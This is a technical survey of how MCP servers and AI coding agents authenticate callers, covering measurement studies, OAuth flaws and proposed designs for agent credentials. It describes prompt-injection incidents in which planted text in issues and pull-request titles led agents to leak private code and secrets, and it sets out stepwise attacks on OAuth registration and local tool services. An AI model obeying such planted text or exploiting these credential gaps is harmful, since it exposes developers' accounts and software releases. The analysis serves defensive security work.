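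The Model Context Protocol project's authorization group discusses credentials for stdio, among other topics. In its November roadmap, the project plans to run HTTP over the stdio pipes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which could let local servers use more of the mechanisms built for remote ones, though the parent process would still have to be trustworthy.

### How one approval serves every caller

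A server can authenticate its user properly and still answer the wrong program. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. Suppose the tool service on the laptop can also post release notes to the company's Slack:

1. The agent asks it to post a message. The tool service has no Slack token yet, so it opens a browser and the developer approves access.
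2. The tool service keeps the resulting token in memory.
3. Before each later post, it checks that it has a token.
4. The install script connects over loopback and asks for a post. The check succeeds, and the tool service posts the script's message as the developer.

The check in step 3 confirms that somebody approved access at some point, but not that this caller may use it. The script can use that access without stealing anything, and Slack cannot detect the problem because the token is valid and comes from the program that should have it.

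According to Huang and colleagues, developers build servers this way because language models often run as outside services that do not reliably pass on the user's identity. The server therefore asks the user directly and saves the answer, which also lets an agent keep working without repeated prompts. The researchers do not consider this design a flaw in MCP's specification, which allows servers to reuse an authorization but does not prescribe how to tie it to a caller.

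### Measuring the problem in source code

To find out how common this is, Huang and colleagues collected 6,137 open-source MCP servers, 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Their software, MCPAuthChecker, analysed each one in three stages:

1. It found the places in the code where a tool request starts to have an effect. This is harder than it sounds because developers register tools in many different ways.
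2. It followed the possible paths from each tool to sensitive operations, such as running commands or reading files, and looked for authorization checks along the way.
3. If a path contained a check but its effect was unclear, the researchers ran the server on their own machine and called the tool. If the call succeeded without a prompt or refusal, they counted the tool as usable under the existing authorization.

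The researchers reported that 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, had missing, cached or reused authorization. To estimate the software's errors, they took a random sample of 100 projects, half from each language group.

| What the software had to find | Missed: Python | Missed: JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives: Python | False positives: JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5.92% | 0% | 7.40% | 8.04% |
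| Authorization | 7.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive operations | 6% | 4% | 9% | 8% |

The second row matters most for the headline figure. If it means that the software missed 8–10% of real authorization checks, some servers classed as insecure do check their callers.

The breakdown by type of flaw also needs care. Added up across all categories of server, it gives these totals:

| Class | Servers | Meaning |
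|---|---|---|
| AuthNone | 1,279 | No authorization check |
| AuthCache | 242 | One check, for instance at startup, whose result the server saves and reuses |
| AuthRuntime | 1,639 | Checks while running, but based on shared memory or applied inconsistently |

The rows add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the 2,846 insecure servers. Presumably some servers have several tools with different flaws and appear in more than one row, so the rows are not shares of a whole. The study also classifies 2,554 servers as secure, which brings the total to 5,400. That total agrees with the percentages in the breakdown but leaves 737 of the 6,137 servers unaccounted for. Insecure servers would make up 52.7% of the 5,400.

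Popularity on GitHub did not predict better security. Only 35% of projects with more than 1,000 stars were classified as secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer, although the popular group had only about 66 projects.

Some of the flaws were serious. One server passed a caller's arguments straight to Git, which can be configured to start other programs, so any caller could use the server to run commands. In a separate review of 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other researchers had already reported two of these.

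But the study's threat model assumes that the attacker can send tool requests to the server, so "insecure" does not mean that an attacker can actually reach it. A stdio server with no check of its own may be following MCP's rules and answering only its parent process. The live tests put stdio and network servers behind the same proxy, which was practical but removed the restriction that normally identifies a stdio server's caller. The 46.4% is better understood as the share of projects that would be unsafe if the wrong program could call them. On the laptop, the tool service listens on loopback, so the install script can call it.

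Huang and colleagues propose that servers create a separate session for each connection during MCP's opening handshake, tie the user's token to it, and check it on every call. Their sample code decides whether to create the session by comparing the client's stated name with a saved one, so a hostile program could pass by giving the right name. MCP's July 2026 revision then removed both the handshake and protocol-level sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that follows the new version has to identify the caller from each request. Over HTTP, it can do this with the OAuth token if different callers have different tokens.

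### Measuring servers on the public internet

In a May 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues studied running servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an MCP handshake, and 7,973 answered correctly. A manual check of 100 of these found one mistake.

| How the server authenticated callers | Servers | Share |
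|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one exposed a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

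The researchers then tested the OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw. They considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a client obtain an ID automatically, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. After they removed duplicates, servers that did not work and servers they could not test, 119 remained, and all of them had at least one flaw.

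The most common flaw affected 114 servers, or 95.8%. These let anyone register a client with any callback address, which makes the following attack possible:

1. The attacker registers a client whose callback is on the attacker's own server, and receives a valid client ID.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real login page with this ID.
3. The victim logs in and approves.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

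PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker started the process and knows *v*. Of the 119 servers, 81 accepted requests without PKCE or with a weak version of it. On 72 servers, including at least 34 of those 81, the approval page did not show the callback address, the one detail that might have revealed the attack.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed each flaw by hand but stopped before taking over any real user's account. Nine of their findings received CVE numbers. They report 325 flaws in all, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

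All 119 servers tested had a flaw, but the sample was far from random. It contained about 5% of the OAuth servers the researchers found, and every server in it supported the feature behind the most common flaw. The researchers also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked the tests, and those may well be better protected. The results therefore don't give the failure rate for OAuth servers in general. They do show that automatic registration is usually set up badly, which is a good reason for MCP to have deprecated it in July.

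The replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, uses a web address as the client ID. The authorization server fetches a document from that address that lists the client's permitted callbacks. An attacker can publish a document only at an address they control, and cannot add a callback to somebody else's document. The scheme offers less protection against programs on the laptop. If the coding agent's document permits a localhost callback, the install script can present the same address as its client ID and listen on localhost itself. Servers have time to switch because MCP keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

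Neither study shows how likely an agent is to use an insecure server. Both count each server once, whether it is an abandoned demonstration or a service with thousands of users. About 85% of the projects that Huang and colleagues collected had 50 stars or fewer, and source code does not show how many people run a server or whether they put it behind other protection. Zhou and colleagues observed real deployments, but not those behind firewalls, on private networks, or running as the local subprocesses for which MCP was designed.

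### Approval by an employer

Some of these weaknesses come from leaving each decision to the user. An employee may connect an agent to dozens of services and approve each one separately, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns that people who see constant prompts start to approve them blindly. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, the system that handles company logins:

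1. The employee logs in to the MCP client through the identity provider. The client stores the ID token it receives, a signed record of the login.
2. When the client needs to use an MCP server, it sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests a grant for that server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's rules, for example which department the employee belongs to. If they allow access, it returns a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
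4. The client presents the ID-JAG to the MCP server's own authorization server, which checks its signature, issuer, intended recipient and expiry time, and returns an access token.
5. The client uses the access token to call the MCP server.

The employee sees no approval page for the server, and an administrator can withdraw access in one place. According to the documentation, withdrawal takes effect immediately. This is certainly true for new grants, but a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry would keep accepting a token issued before the withdrawal until it expired.

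The extension became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic added it to Claude and Claude Code. Atlassian has it in private beta for its own MCP server. The extension is useful only when an identity provider, a client and an authorization server all support it, according to the Model Context Protocol project's interest group for the extension. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* describes interoperability tests of different companies' products, with results due between 7 and 9 December 2026.

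This extension gives the MCP server better evidence about the employee and about whether the employer approved the connection, but no new evidence about the process on the employee's computer. If the install script can read the stored ID token, it may be able to request its own ID-JAG, unless the identity provider also requires the client to authenticate with a key or secret that the script cannot use. The employee would not see an approval page that might reveal the attempt.

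The extension also does not cover jobs that run without an employee involved. For background services, the Model Context Protocol documentation recommends another optional extension, OAuth Client Credentials, which lets the program authenticate as itself.

### Gateways that record both the user and the agent

A company with dozens of MCP servers can also put a single gateway in front of them all. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, August 2026) describes one that was already in use. Before that, each team had chosen its own method. Some servers had no authentication, and others used one API key for all callers. When an employee left, someone had to contact every team to remove their access.

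The gateway authenticates callers through the company's login system and then finds the credential for the server they want. The servers behind it only have to verify the gateway's tokens, using a shared software library.

An ordinary OAuth token names one party. If an agent uses a token that names only the developer, the server's log will not show whether the developer or the agent made a request. The gateway solves this with token exchange, an OAuth standard for trading one token for another:

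1. The developer logs in, and the agent receives a token that names the developer and is intended for the agent's own application.
2. The agent sends this token to the company's login system and requests one for the gateway.
3. The login system checks that the first token was meant for this agent. Kumar and colleagues say the most common mistake is to check for the gateway's name here instead.
4. It issues a new signed token with the developer in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.
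5. The gateway checks the token, decides whether the developer may use the requested tool, and records both names.

If the agent calls another agent, a further exchange adds another level to the `act` field, so the final token lists the whole chain.

The gateway does not let unattended programs act as users. A nightly job, for example, authenticates as a service account, which belongs to a program, and cannot obtain a token that names a person. When a person requests a tool that runs under a service account, the gateway first checks whether that person may use the account. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool would gain all of the account's privileges, which would be another confused deputy problem.

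Kumar and colleagues report that security reviewers could see from one log what every agent had done for every user in the previous month. They give no measurements of attacks prevented, errors or delays, so their paper is evidence that a company can run such a system, but it doesn't show how much safer the system is. The system's service accounts also log in by sending a password directly, a dated method that OAuth 2.1 dropped.

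The `act` field is only as reliable as the way the login system identifies the agent. A company's agents often share a credential, as Carleton observed of agents hosted on platforms, and the field would then name the same agent for all of them. It also cannot distinguish an agent from a subprocess that has copied the agent's token.

When a person logs in directly, Kumar and colleagues' gateway stores the OAuth token and gives the client a session handle, a random-looking value that the client sends with each call. This keeps the token off the laptop, but the handle works much like a bearer token for the gateway. An install script that found the handle could use every tool the developer can, and the gateway would record the developer as the caller.

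### Proposals for key-bound tokens and workload identity

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet include DPoP or workload identity, which would reduce the need for bearer tokens and stored API keys. In March 2026 the project's roadmap listed proposals for both, SEP-1932 and SEP-1933, as under review but outside its priorities.

By August, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project had made both a priority. It explained that its authorization rules were designed for a person approving access in a browser, but more and more callers were agents running in the cloud for users who were not present. Existing servers often handled these agents with pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

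Progress since then has been slow. As of 26 November, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's index of proposals did not list either one as accepted or final. The November roadmap still lists finishing the DPoP specification as a goal and assigns both topics to an agent identity working group that is only now forming. It also moved the next MCP release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and proposals for that release must be final about two and a half months earlier. For now, MCP's rules require a bearer token on every authorized HTTP request.

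## Authenticators that hold keys outside the agent (from 2025)

A bearer token is safer where the agent cannot read it. A developer can keep tokens in a separate program that uses them for the agent, but most agent tooling still leaves static secrets where the agent can read them. Ganesan cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. GitGuardian, which searches public GitHub for leaked secrets, found 24,008 in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

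### Proxies that insert a credential

The simplest such program is a credential broker that works as a proxy, passing the agent's requests on to outside services. On the developer's laptop, it could work like this:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request for npm, with no token or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The proxy checks that the destination is on its list.
3. It adds the npm token and sends the request on over its own encrypted connection.
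4. It returns npm's reply to the agent.

Anthropic built a proxy of this kind for the web version of Claude Code, which launched in October 2025 and runs the coding agent in a cloud sandbox. Git inside the sandbox authenticates to the proxy with a limited credential. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the Git operation, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing only to the permitted branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token.

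With a proxy, planted text cannot make the model reveal the token, and the install script will not find it in the agent's files or environment. The list of destinations is essential because without it, planted text could make the agent send a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would add the token.

The install script can still send requests to the proxy. If the proxy serves every program that can reach it, it will add the token to the script's requests too, so it has to identify its callers like any other broker. In Anthropic's sandbox, the limited credential shows which sandbox a request came from, but any program in that sandbox that can read the credential can use it. Some services also let callers create new tokens, so a script with access to the proxy could request one and read it in the reply.

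Ganesan objects that vaults and proxies follow no common standard and that the hidden secret is still a bearer token. An attacker who breaks into the proxy can use the token from anywhere.

### The Agent Authenticator and its four keys

Ganesan's own design, the Agent Authenticator, replaces stored tokens with private keys where services support such keys. It borrows from passkeys, which unattended agents cannot use. The authenticator is a background program that keeps keys in secure hardware and signs requests for agents. On a laptop, it has to run outside the agent's account or sandbox.

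| Key | Holder | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The developer's passkey device | Signs permissions and approvals | Long |
| Identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signs one agent's requests to one service | On a laptop, until the permission ends; in the cloud, one task |
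| Evidence key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signs the record of actions | Replaced at regular intervals |

The model can initiate an action but cannot set the destination that goes into the signature. The runtime takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, much as a browser does for a passkey. If planted text leads the agent to a fake npm site, the authenticator has no credential key for that site, and the real site would reject a signature that names the fake one. This protection does not help if planted text leads the agent to request a malicious release on the real npm.

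The authenticator depends on the runtime for the destination, so a program that can alter or impersonate the runtime could supply a false one. Ganesan requires the authenticator to run in a separate account or sandbox but does not require this of the runtime, so other code running as the same user may be able to attack the runtime.

### Assurance levels

TPMs, phones and confidential VMs use different formats for evidence about their keys. A verifier checks the evidence and the authenticator reports one of four levels, so each service doesn't need to support every format.

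| Level | How the key is protected |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In software |
| AL1 | In an operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or by cloud workload identity alone |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, on a host whose software is not isolated |
| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime |

A service could then require, for example, AL2 and human approval for publishing. A laptop with a TPM or Secure Enclave would typically reach AL2.

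A single number also omits differences that can matter. For example, SEV-SNP counts as AL3, although Shen and Qin extracted the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD's servers. A service that receives only the level depends on the verifier to downgrade those machines. Like key attestation, the level does not identify the calling process.

### Mandates signed by a person

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do with its credential. It identifies the agent's key and the authenticator. It also lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum assurance level and the expiry time, and states whether the agent may delegate to another agent. A delegated mandate can only be narrower than the original, and the second agent's key needs its own attestation.

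If npm supported the design, the developer would register an agent as follows:

1. The runtime asks npm to register the agent, and npm returns a nonce.
2. The authenticator creates a credential key for npm and an attestation that includes the nonce.
3. It shows the developer a draft mandate in plain language, on the laptop or on a phone.
4. The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, using the mandate's hash as the challenge.
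5. npm checks the attestation, the passkey signature and the mandate. It stores the agent's public key under the developer's account as a credential that the developer can revoke separately.

Step 4 works with existing passkey devices, but their prompts normally show the name of a website, not what the challenge means. The developer must trust whatever program displays the mandate. Malware on the laptop could show one mandate and have the developer sign another. A phone avoids this if it computes the hash from the text it displays.

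A passkey also works only for the website that registered it. npm would have to host the signing page itself or accept a passkey from another site, and Ganesan does not say which.

### A routine request

Suppose the mandate lets the agent download the company's private npm packages without asking but requires approval for each release. A download goes like this:

1. The runtime connects to npm, which sends a fresh challenge.
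2. The runtime gives the authenticator the challenge, the destination and the requested action.
3. The authenticator checks that the request comes from a process it launched. It also checks that the mandate permits this service and action and has not expired, and that the assurance level still holds.
4. It fills in a structure called AgentData, and the secure hardware signs it with the agent's credential key.
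5. npm checks the result and returns a short-lived access token tied to the same key through DPoP.
6. The runtime downloads the package, using the token and a proof signed by the authenticator.

AgentData contains everything npm needs to judge the request:

| Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Service's identifier and web origin | Prevents use at another service |
| Service's challenge | Prevents replay |
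| Credential identifier | Tells npm which public key to use |
| Hash of the mandate | Links the request to what the developer signed |
| Assurance level | Lets npm apply its own minimum |
| Counter | Helps reveal a copied key |
| Action | States what the agent wants to do |
| `mb` flag | Indicates that the action is within the mandate |
| `ha` flag | Indicates that a person approved this particular action |

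npm then makes these checks in order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service identifier and origin are npm's own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter is higher than last time.
6. The mandate's hash matches the registered mandate, which has not expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and npm's own policy.
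9. If the action needs approval, a valid approval of this AgentData is attached.

A company's identity provider may handle the policy checks, but the service always does the cryptographic ones itself.

The fifth check could lock out a legitimate agent. If the counter has not increased, the service treats the key as copied and revokes the credential. But an agent often makes several requests at once, and if a slow connection delays number 11, number 12 may arrive first. A real service would need to allow for this.

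### A request that needs approval

When the agent tries to publish a release, the authenticator prepares AgentData with the `ha` flag set and sends a summary of the action to the developer's phone. The developer approves with a passkey, which signs the hash of the AgentData. The authenticator adds this approval to its own signature, and npm verifies it in the ninth check.

The approval cannot authorize a second request because npm accepts the challenge in the AgentData only once. The process is the same for an agent in the cloud, since only the phone needs to be near the developer.

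The developer approves only the details that the action includes. The planted README contained an instruction for the agent to add a malicious file to an otherwise ordinary release. If the phone shows only the package name and version, the developer has no reason to refuse. Ganesan does not require the action to include a hash of the release.

After checking the approval, npm issues an access token, which the runtime uses to upload the files. A DPoP proof does not cover those files, so a program that could get signatures from the authenticator might still upload files that were not approved. To prevent this, npm would have to limit the token to the approved version and compare the upload with an approved hash.

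### The action record

The authenticator also keeps a record of each request it signs or refuses. The record names the agent, the person behind the mandate, the action, its target and the authenticator's decision. Each entry leads to the next through a hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record and *h*ᵢ is the new head of the chain. Changing an old record changes every later head. The authenticator includes the current head in each signed request, so the services it contacts hold copies that the laptop's owner cannot alter. It also registers heads from time to time with a transparency service, a public log that makes later deletions detectable.

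A host administrator can stop the authenticator, but a gap in its regular signed messages would reveal the interruption. The authenticator does not observe file edits and other local actions, because they need no credential. The runtime can report these actions, and the record labels such reports as the runtime's claims.

The record shows what the authenticator allowed, which may differ from what the service then did. It is also no more accurate than the authenticator's identification of the caller. If the install script gets a signature, the record will attribute the script's request to the agent.

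### Which processes get a signature

The authenticator signs only for processes it launched, which it recognizes by their ancestry and, where possible, their code signatures. Ganesan expects this check to stop hostile code running as the same user, such as a compromised package's install script.

An ancestry check alone would accept the script, however, because the agent starts it. Ganesan's definition of an agent includes every process it starts. A stricter rule would accept only the runtime, so the script would have to impersonate the runtime or get it to make the request.

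Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature, and relies on human approval for high-risk actions. The script can't forge an approval, but it may not need one for actions the mandate allows as routine.

Nobody has yet tested these protections in practice. Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. The security argument is informal, but Ganesan plans to model the protocol with a verifier such as Tamarin and prove that signatures work only at the intended service, that nobody can replay an approval, and that delegation only narrows authority. Even proving these properties would not show which local process requested a signature.

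Ganesan also applies the design to five past incidents and judges from incident reports that it would have blocked three and contained two. This assumes that the affected services had adopted the design and that old credentials were gone. For instance, Ganesan expects one attack to fail because there would be no credentials on disk, but a single leftover token would make that untrue.

Adoption would probably be gradual, so Ganesan fits the design to existing protocols. In Git, the authenticator would supply tokens as a credential helper. In a company login system, its signed assertion would identify the agent, while the ID-JAG exchange would identify the user. The MCP version relies on DPoP and workload identity, which MCP had not accepted as of late November. If a service supports none of these methods, the authenticator may get an ordinary token through a broker. It hides the token from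 the model and records the action at AL1 or below.

### AAuth

Hardt (2026) notes in *AAuth Protocol* that an OAuth client ID identifies an application, so every copy of a coding agent can have the same one, and that the ID isn't meaningful outside the server that issued it. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes giving each agent instance its own signing key and an identifier such as `aauth:planner.7f3c@vendor.example`. A service or administrator could then revoke one compromised instance without affecting the others.

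A server called the agent provider issues a token that connects the identifier to the key and should last no more than 24 hours. The agent signs every request, so a copied token is useless without the key. The signature covers the method, host, path and token. For requests to the servers that grant permissions, it must also cover the body. Other services have to require this themselves, and npm would need to do so to prevent a proxy from swapping a release in transit.

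The agent may also have a person server, chosen by the user, that vouches for the user and handles consent. What a service learns depends on which of five access modes it uses:

| Mode | What the service learns | Receives the agent's identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | Yes |
| Resource-managed | Which person it acts for, through the service's own login | Yes |
| Person identity | Which person it acts for, from the person server | No |
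| Person-server authorization | The person and the access they agreed to | No |
| Federated authorization | The person and a decision from the service's policy server | No |

Hardt withholds the identifier in the last three modes so that users can change agents without losing their history with a service, and services cannot favour particular products. In those modes, npm therefore could not write a rule for one named agent. The September 2026 revision also removed a field that named earlier agents in a chain of requests. The person server keeps that information instead.

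#### How an agent gets its first token

*AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, April 2026) set out a fixed procedure for giving web and mobile agents their first token. The user approves the agent at the person server, the agent supplies an attestation from its platform, and it then receives the token. Hardt warned that without attestation, an attacker who intercepted the approval could obtain tokens on a machine the user did not control.

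In early May, Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance*, replaced the procedure with optional advice. Agent providers now decide whether to require attestation, and the person server connects an agent to its user when the agent first contacts it. The advice recommends two keys, a durable one for renewals and a temporary one for ordinary requests. Renewal works like this:

1. The agent creates a new temporary key pair.
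2. It signs a statement containing the new public key with its durable key.
3. It sends the statement to the agent provider in a request signed with the temporary key.
4. The provider checks both signatures and its own policy, then issues a new token for the temporary key, typically for one hour.

If a temporary key leaks, the thief can use it only until the token expires. The durable key can stay in secure hardware, although Hardt notes that malicious code in the agent application could still use it there.

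One such use may be enough to give the install script's author access from another computer. The author could create a temporary key on that computer and have the script use the durable key to sign the temporary key's public half. The provider would then issue a valid token for the temporary key, because nothing in the four steps shows the provider where that key is.

The advice for desktop programs is still marked "TBD". Self-hosted agents can act as their own provider by publishing their key on a domain the user controls, which might suit the developer's laptop. The protocol draft's main text allows them to issue their own tokens, but an appendix contradicts this by requiring a separate provider.

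AAuth is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF. Hardt lists four implementations and describes all of them as exploratory.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, and the service at the end of the chain may need to know who authorized the work. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes a token that records each step. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol. In one example:

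1. A company's system signs the first block, which lets a coordinating agent use any tool, spend up to $5 and allow up to three delegations.
2. The coordinator adds a block for a research agent, limiting it to searching, browsing and 50 cents.
3. The research agent adds a block for a short-lived helper, which may only search and spend 10 cents.
4. The helper does the search and adds its cost and a hash of the result.

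Each party signs its own block. A service can check the chain with public keys and reject any block that grants more than the previous one. An agent can narrow its authority for a helper without contacting an authorization server, which ordinary OAuth does not allow.

With a real language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the checks took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749 across ten runs on one computer. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token.

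Each budget limit applies to a single token, and the service does not add up spending, so an agent with a 50-cent limit could give ten helpers 50 cents each. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

Prakash tested AIP against six types of attack, repeating each 100 times. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, though the repetition makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types. The two they missed broke rules specific to AIP, which limits the number of delegations and requires a reason for each one. The reason can be any non-empty text.

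A more important problem for caller authentication is that a valid chain does not prove who is presenting it. In Prakash's full walkthrough, the specialist agent sends the chain to a search server without signing anything with its own key. The server can confirm that the coordinator delegated to this specialist, but not that the specialist is the caller. If the install script copied the chain, the script could present it until the chain expired. Prakash acknowledges that an attacker can replay a token during its lifetime and recommends lifetimes under an hour, encrypted connections and nonces. The first version has no working revocation system.

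### Condition-bounded credentials

A valid signature usually shows only that somebody could use the key. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026), all at the security company WinMagic, propose keys that work only while certain conditions hold. A condition might be that the laptop started approved software, that its security settings are correct or that a verified user is present.

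The key stays in secure hardware, and the laptop itself checks the policy's conditions. If the policy requires the developer's presence and the developer walks away, the key can't be used for the next signature. Nobody has to send a revocation message, and the credential doesn't need a short lifetime to limit the damage from theft.

A service has to make four checks before it accepts such a credential:

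- An authority it trusts approved the agent or device.
- The other end of this connection holds the registered key.
- There is evidence that the expected conditions control the key's use.
- That evidence is recent enough.

If any check fails, the service must refuse the request. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues stress that a signature over the connection satisfies only the second check. Without evidence of the policy, the service has only a claim that the conditions apply.

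The conditions also take effect only when the agent needs another signature, so an open connection continues to work after the developer leaves unless the service closes it. In a follow-up, *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (August 2026), Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary compare two ways to use these keys with OAuth. Mutual TLS checks the key once per connection, while DPoP checks it on every request. They recommend using server nonces with DPoP to limit the use of proofs signed in advance.

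An agent that works overnight needs an exception, so Nguyen-Huu and colleagues would let the user authorize it in advance for a limited period. During that period, the credential works more like an ordinary token. They recommend keeping such periods to a minimum.

The install script often runs when all the conditions for using the key hold, because the developer is at the keyboard and the laptop is healthy. The key is then available to the agent and possibly to the script. Software observes many of the conditions, so a host administrator could also try to interfere with those observations. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues concede that a deep enough compromise could do this. Copying a virtual machine may also copy the key in its virtual TPM, unless the platform ties the key to the original machine.

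### Device, process, agent and person

Each design gives a service different information about the caller:

| Design | Which device? | Which process? | Which agent? | On whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential-inserting proxy | Not shown | Only if the proxy checks locally | Not shown by the inserted token | The account that owns the token |
| Agent Authenticator | A device with an attested key | A local check that the service cannot verify | One key for each agent and service | The person who signed the mandate |
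| AAuth | Optional evidence for the agent provider | Not shown | One key for each instance; identifier visible in two modes | The person, in four of the five modes |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Not shown | Not shown | The agents named in the chain, without proof of who is presenting it | Whoever signed the first block |
| Condition-bounded credentials | A device with a hardware key, and its condition | Only as well as the platform can measure it | The agent or workload registered to the key | A present user, if the policy requires one |

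A service could combine several of them. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe their credential as evidence about the caller only and leave delegation and human approval to other systems. If a service combined these kinds of evidence, each piece would refer to a hash of the same action, so that an approval for one release could not be used with a request for another.

The process column would remain the weakest, because even the Agent Authenticator depends on software checks on the host. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines with their own attestation. These could separate an agent from the developer's other programs. Separating it from the install script would also require the runtime to start the agent's subprocesses in another virtual machine.

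## What a compromised host can still do

None of the designs for agents lets a service reliably tell which local process requested a signature, so an attacker on the developer's laptop may still be able to act as the agent. The damage depends on what the attacker can copy, what they can use while they have access, and what remains after someone removes them.

Suppose the laptop is better protected than most. Its credential broker keeps its private key in the TPM, with no PIN because the agent works unattended. Suppose also that npm supports key-bound tokens and gives the broker one that lasts an hour. A GitHub token and an SSH key are still in ordinary files.

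### Planted text

An attacker who controls only text, such as the README, can copy whatever the agent can read and send elsewhere. Ganesan lists two incidents of this kind. In 2025 an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public GitHub repository, and an agent that read them copied material from private repositories into a public pull request (a proposed code change). In 2026 a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents running in automated jobs, and they leaked the secrets in their environment. On the laptop, the agent could leak the GitHub token and the SSH key, but not the TPM key. A thief could not use the npm token without the TPM key.

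The attacker can also do damage without copying a credential. In the 2025 incident, the agent used its own token, which covered every repository the user could reach. On the laptop, the text could lead to a malicious release that passes every authentication check.

Closing the conversation removes the text from the model's input, but it doesn't undo releases or commits. The agent may also have saved the attacker's instructions in a notes file that it reads at the start of each session. If it ran a program that the README recommended, the attacker now has code on the laptop.

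### Same-user code

The install script can copy the GitHub token, the SSH key and the npm token without manipulating a model, but it can't copy the TPM key. While the script runs, it may be able to get signatures from the TPM, logins from ssh-agent and releases from the tool service. It can also start the developer's AI tools, which are already logged in.

After the developer deletes the script, the script's author still has the copied files. The GitHub token works until it expires or someone revokes it. The npm token works only with proofs the script signed before it was deleted, and server nonces limit those to a few minutes. The author may keep access for longer if the script added a paired device, a new SSH key on the developer's GitHub account, a program that starts at login or something similar.

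The script may also be able to gain administrator rights. Many shells run a file such as `~/.bashrc` whenever the developer opens a terminal, and any program running under the developer's account can edit that file. The script could use it to install a fake `sudo`, the command for running something as administrator, that records the developer's password the next time they type it.

### Host administrator

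An attacker with administrator rights can read every ordinary program's memory, including the broker's, and so obtain each new npm token, any private key held in software and any PIN the developer types. They cannot copy the TPM key unless the chip has a flaw, but they can use it whenever the laptop is on. They can also change what the screen displays, so a confirmation dialog on the laptop no longer proves that the developer approved the real request.

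Deleting the malware may not remove this attacker, who may have altered the operating system to hide files and processes. They may also have changed the bootloader or, in the worst case, the firmware, where changes survive an ordinary reinstallation.

### The methods compared

The table shows how far each method prevents an attacker from publishing a release as the developer.

| Method | Planted text | Same-user code | Host administrator | Someone with physical access |
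|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system check on the caller | No help: the genuine runtime sends the request | Partial: the script may share an interpreter with the tool service or go through a permitted program | No help: the attacker controls the kernel's answers | No help: another operating system can bypass the check |
| Key in secure hardware | No help: the agent may use the key | Prevents copying, but the script can request signatures | Usually prevents copying, but not use | Usually prevents copying; a weak or missing PIN may allow use |
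| Remote attestation of the laptop | No help: the text changes no measured code | No help: the script starts after the measured boot | Partial: reveals a changed bootloader, but not a later attack on the kernel | Partial: reveals another operating system, but hardware attacks may defeat it |
| Device enrollment | No help: the request comes from an enrolled laptop | No help: the script runs on that laptop | No help: the attacker can use the laptop's identity | Helps after the owner reports the theft and the company revokes the device |
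| Short-lived bearer token | Limits how long a leaked copy works | Limits later use, but the script can get new tokens while it runs | Limits later use, but the attacker can read each new token | Helps: tokens on the disk will probably have expired |
| Key-bound token with a hardware key and server nonces | Makes a leaked copy useless, but the agent can still publish | Makes a copy almost useless elsewhere, but the script can get signatures while it runs | Same limit, since the attacker can use the TPM | Depends on whether the thief can use the key |
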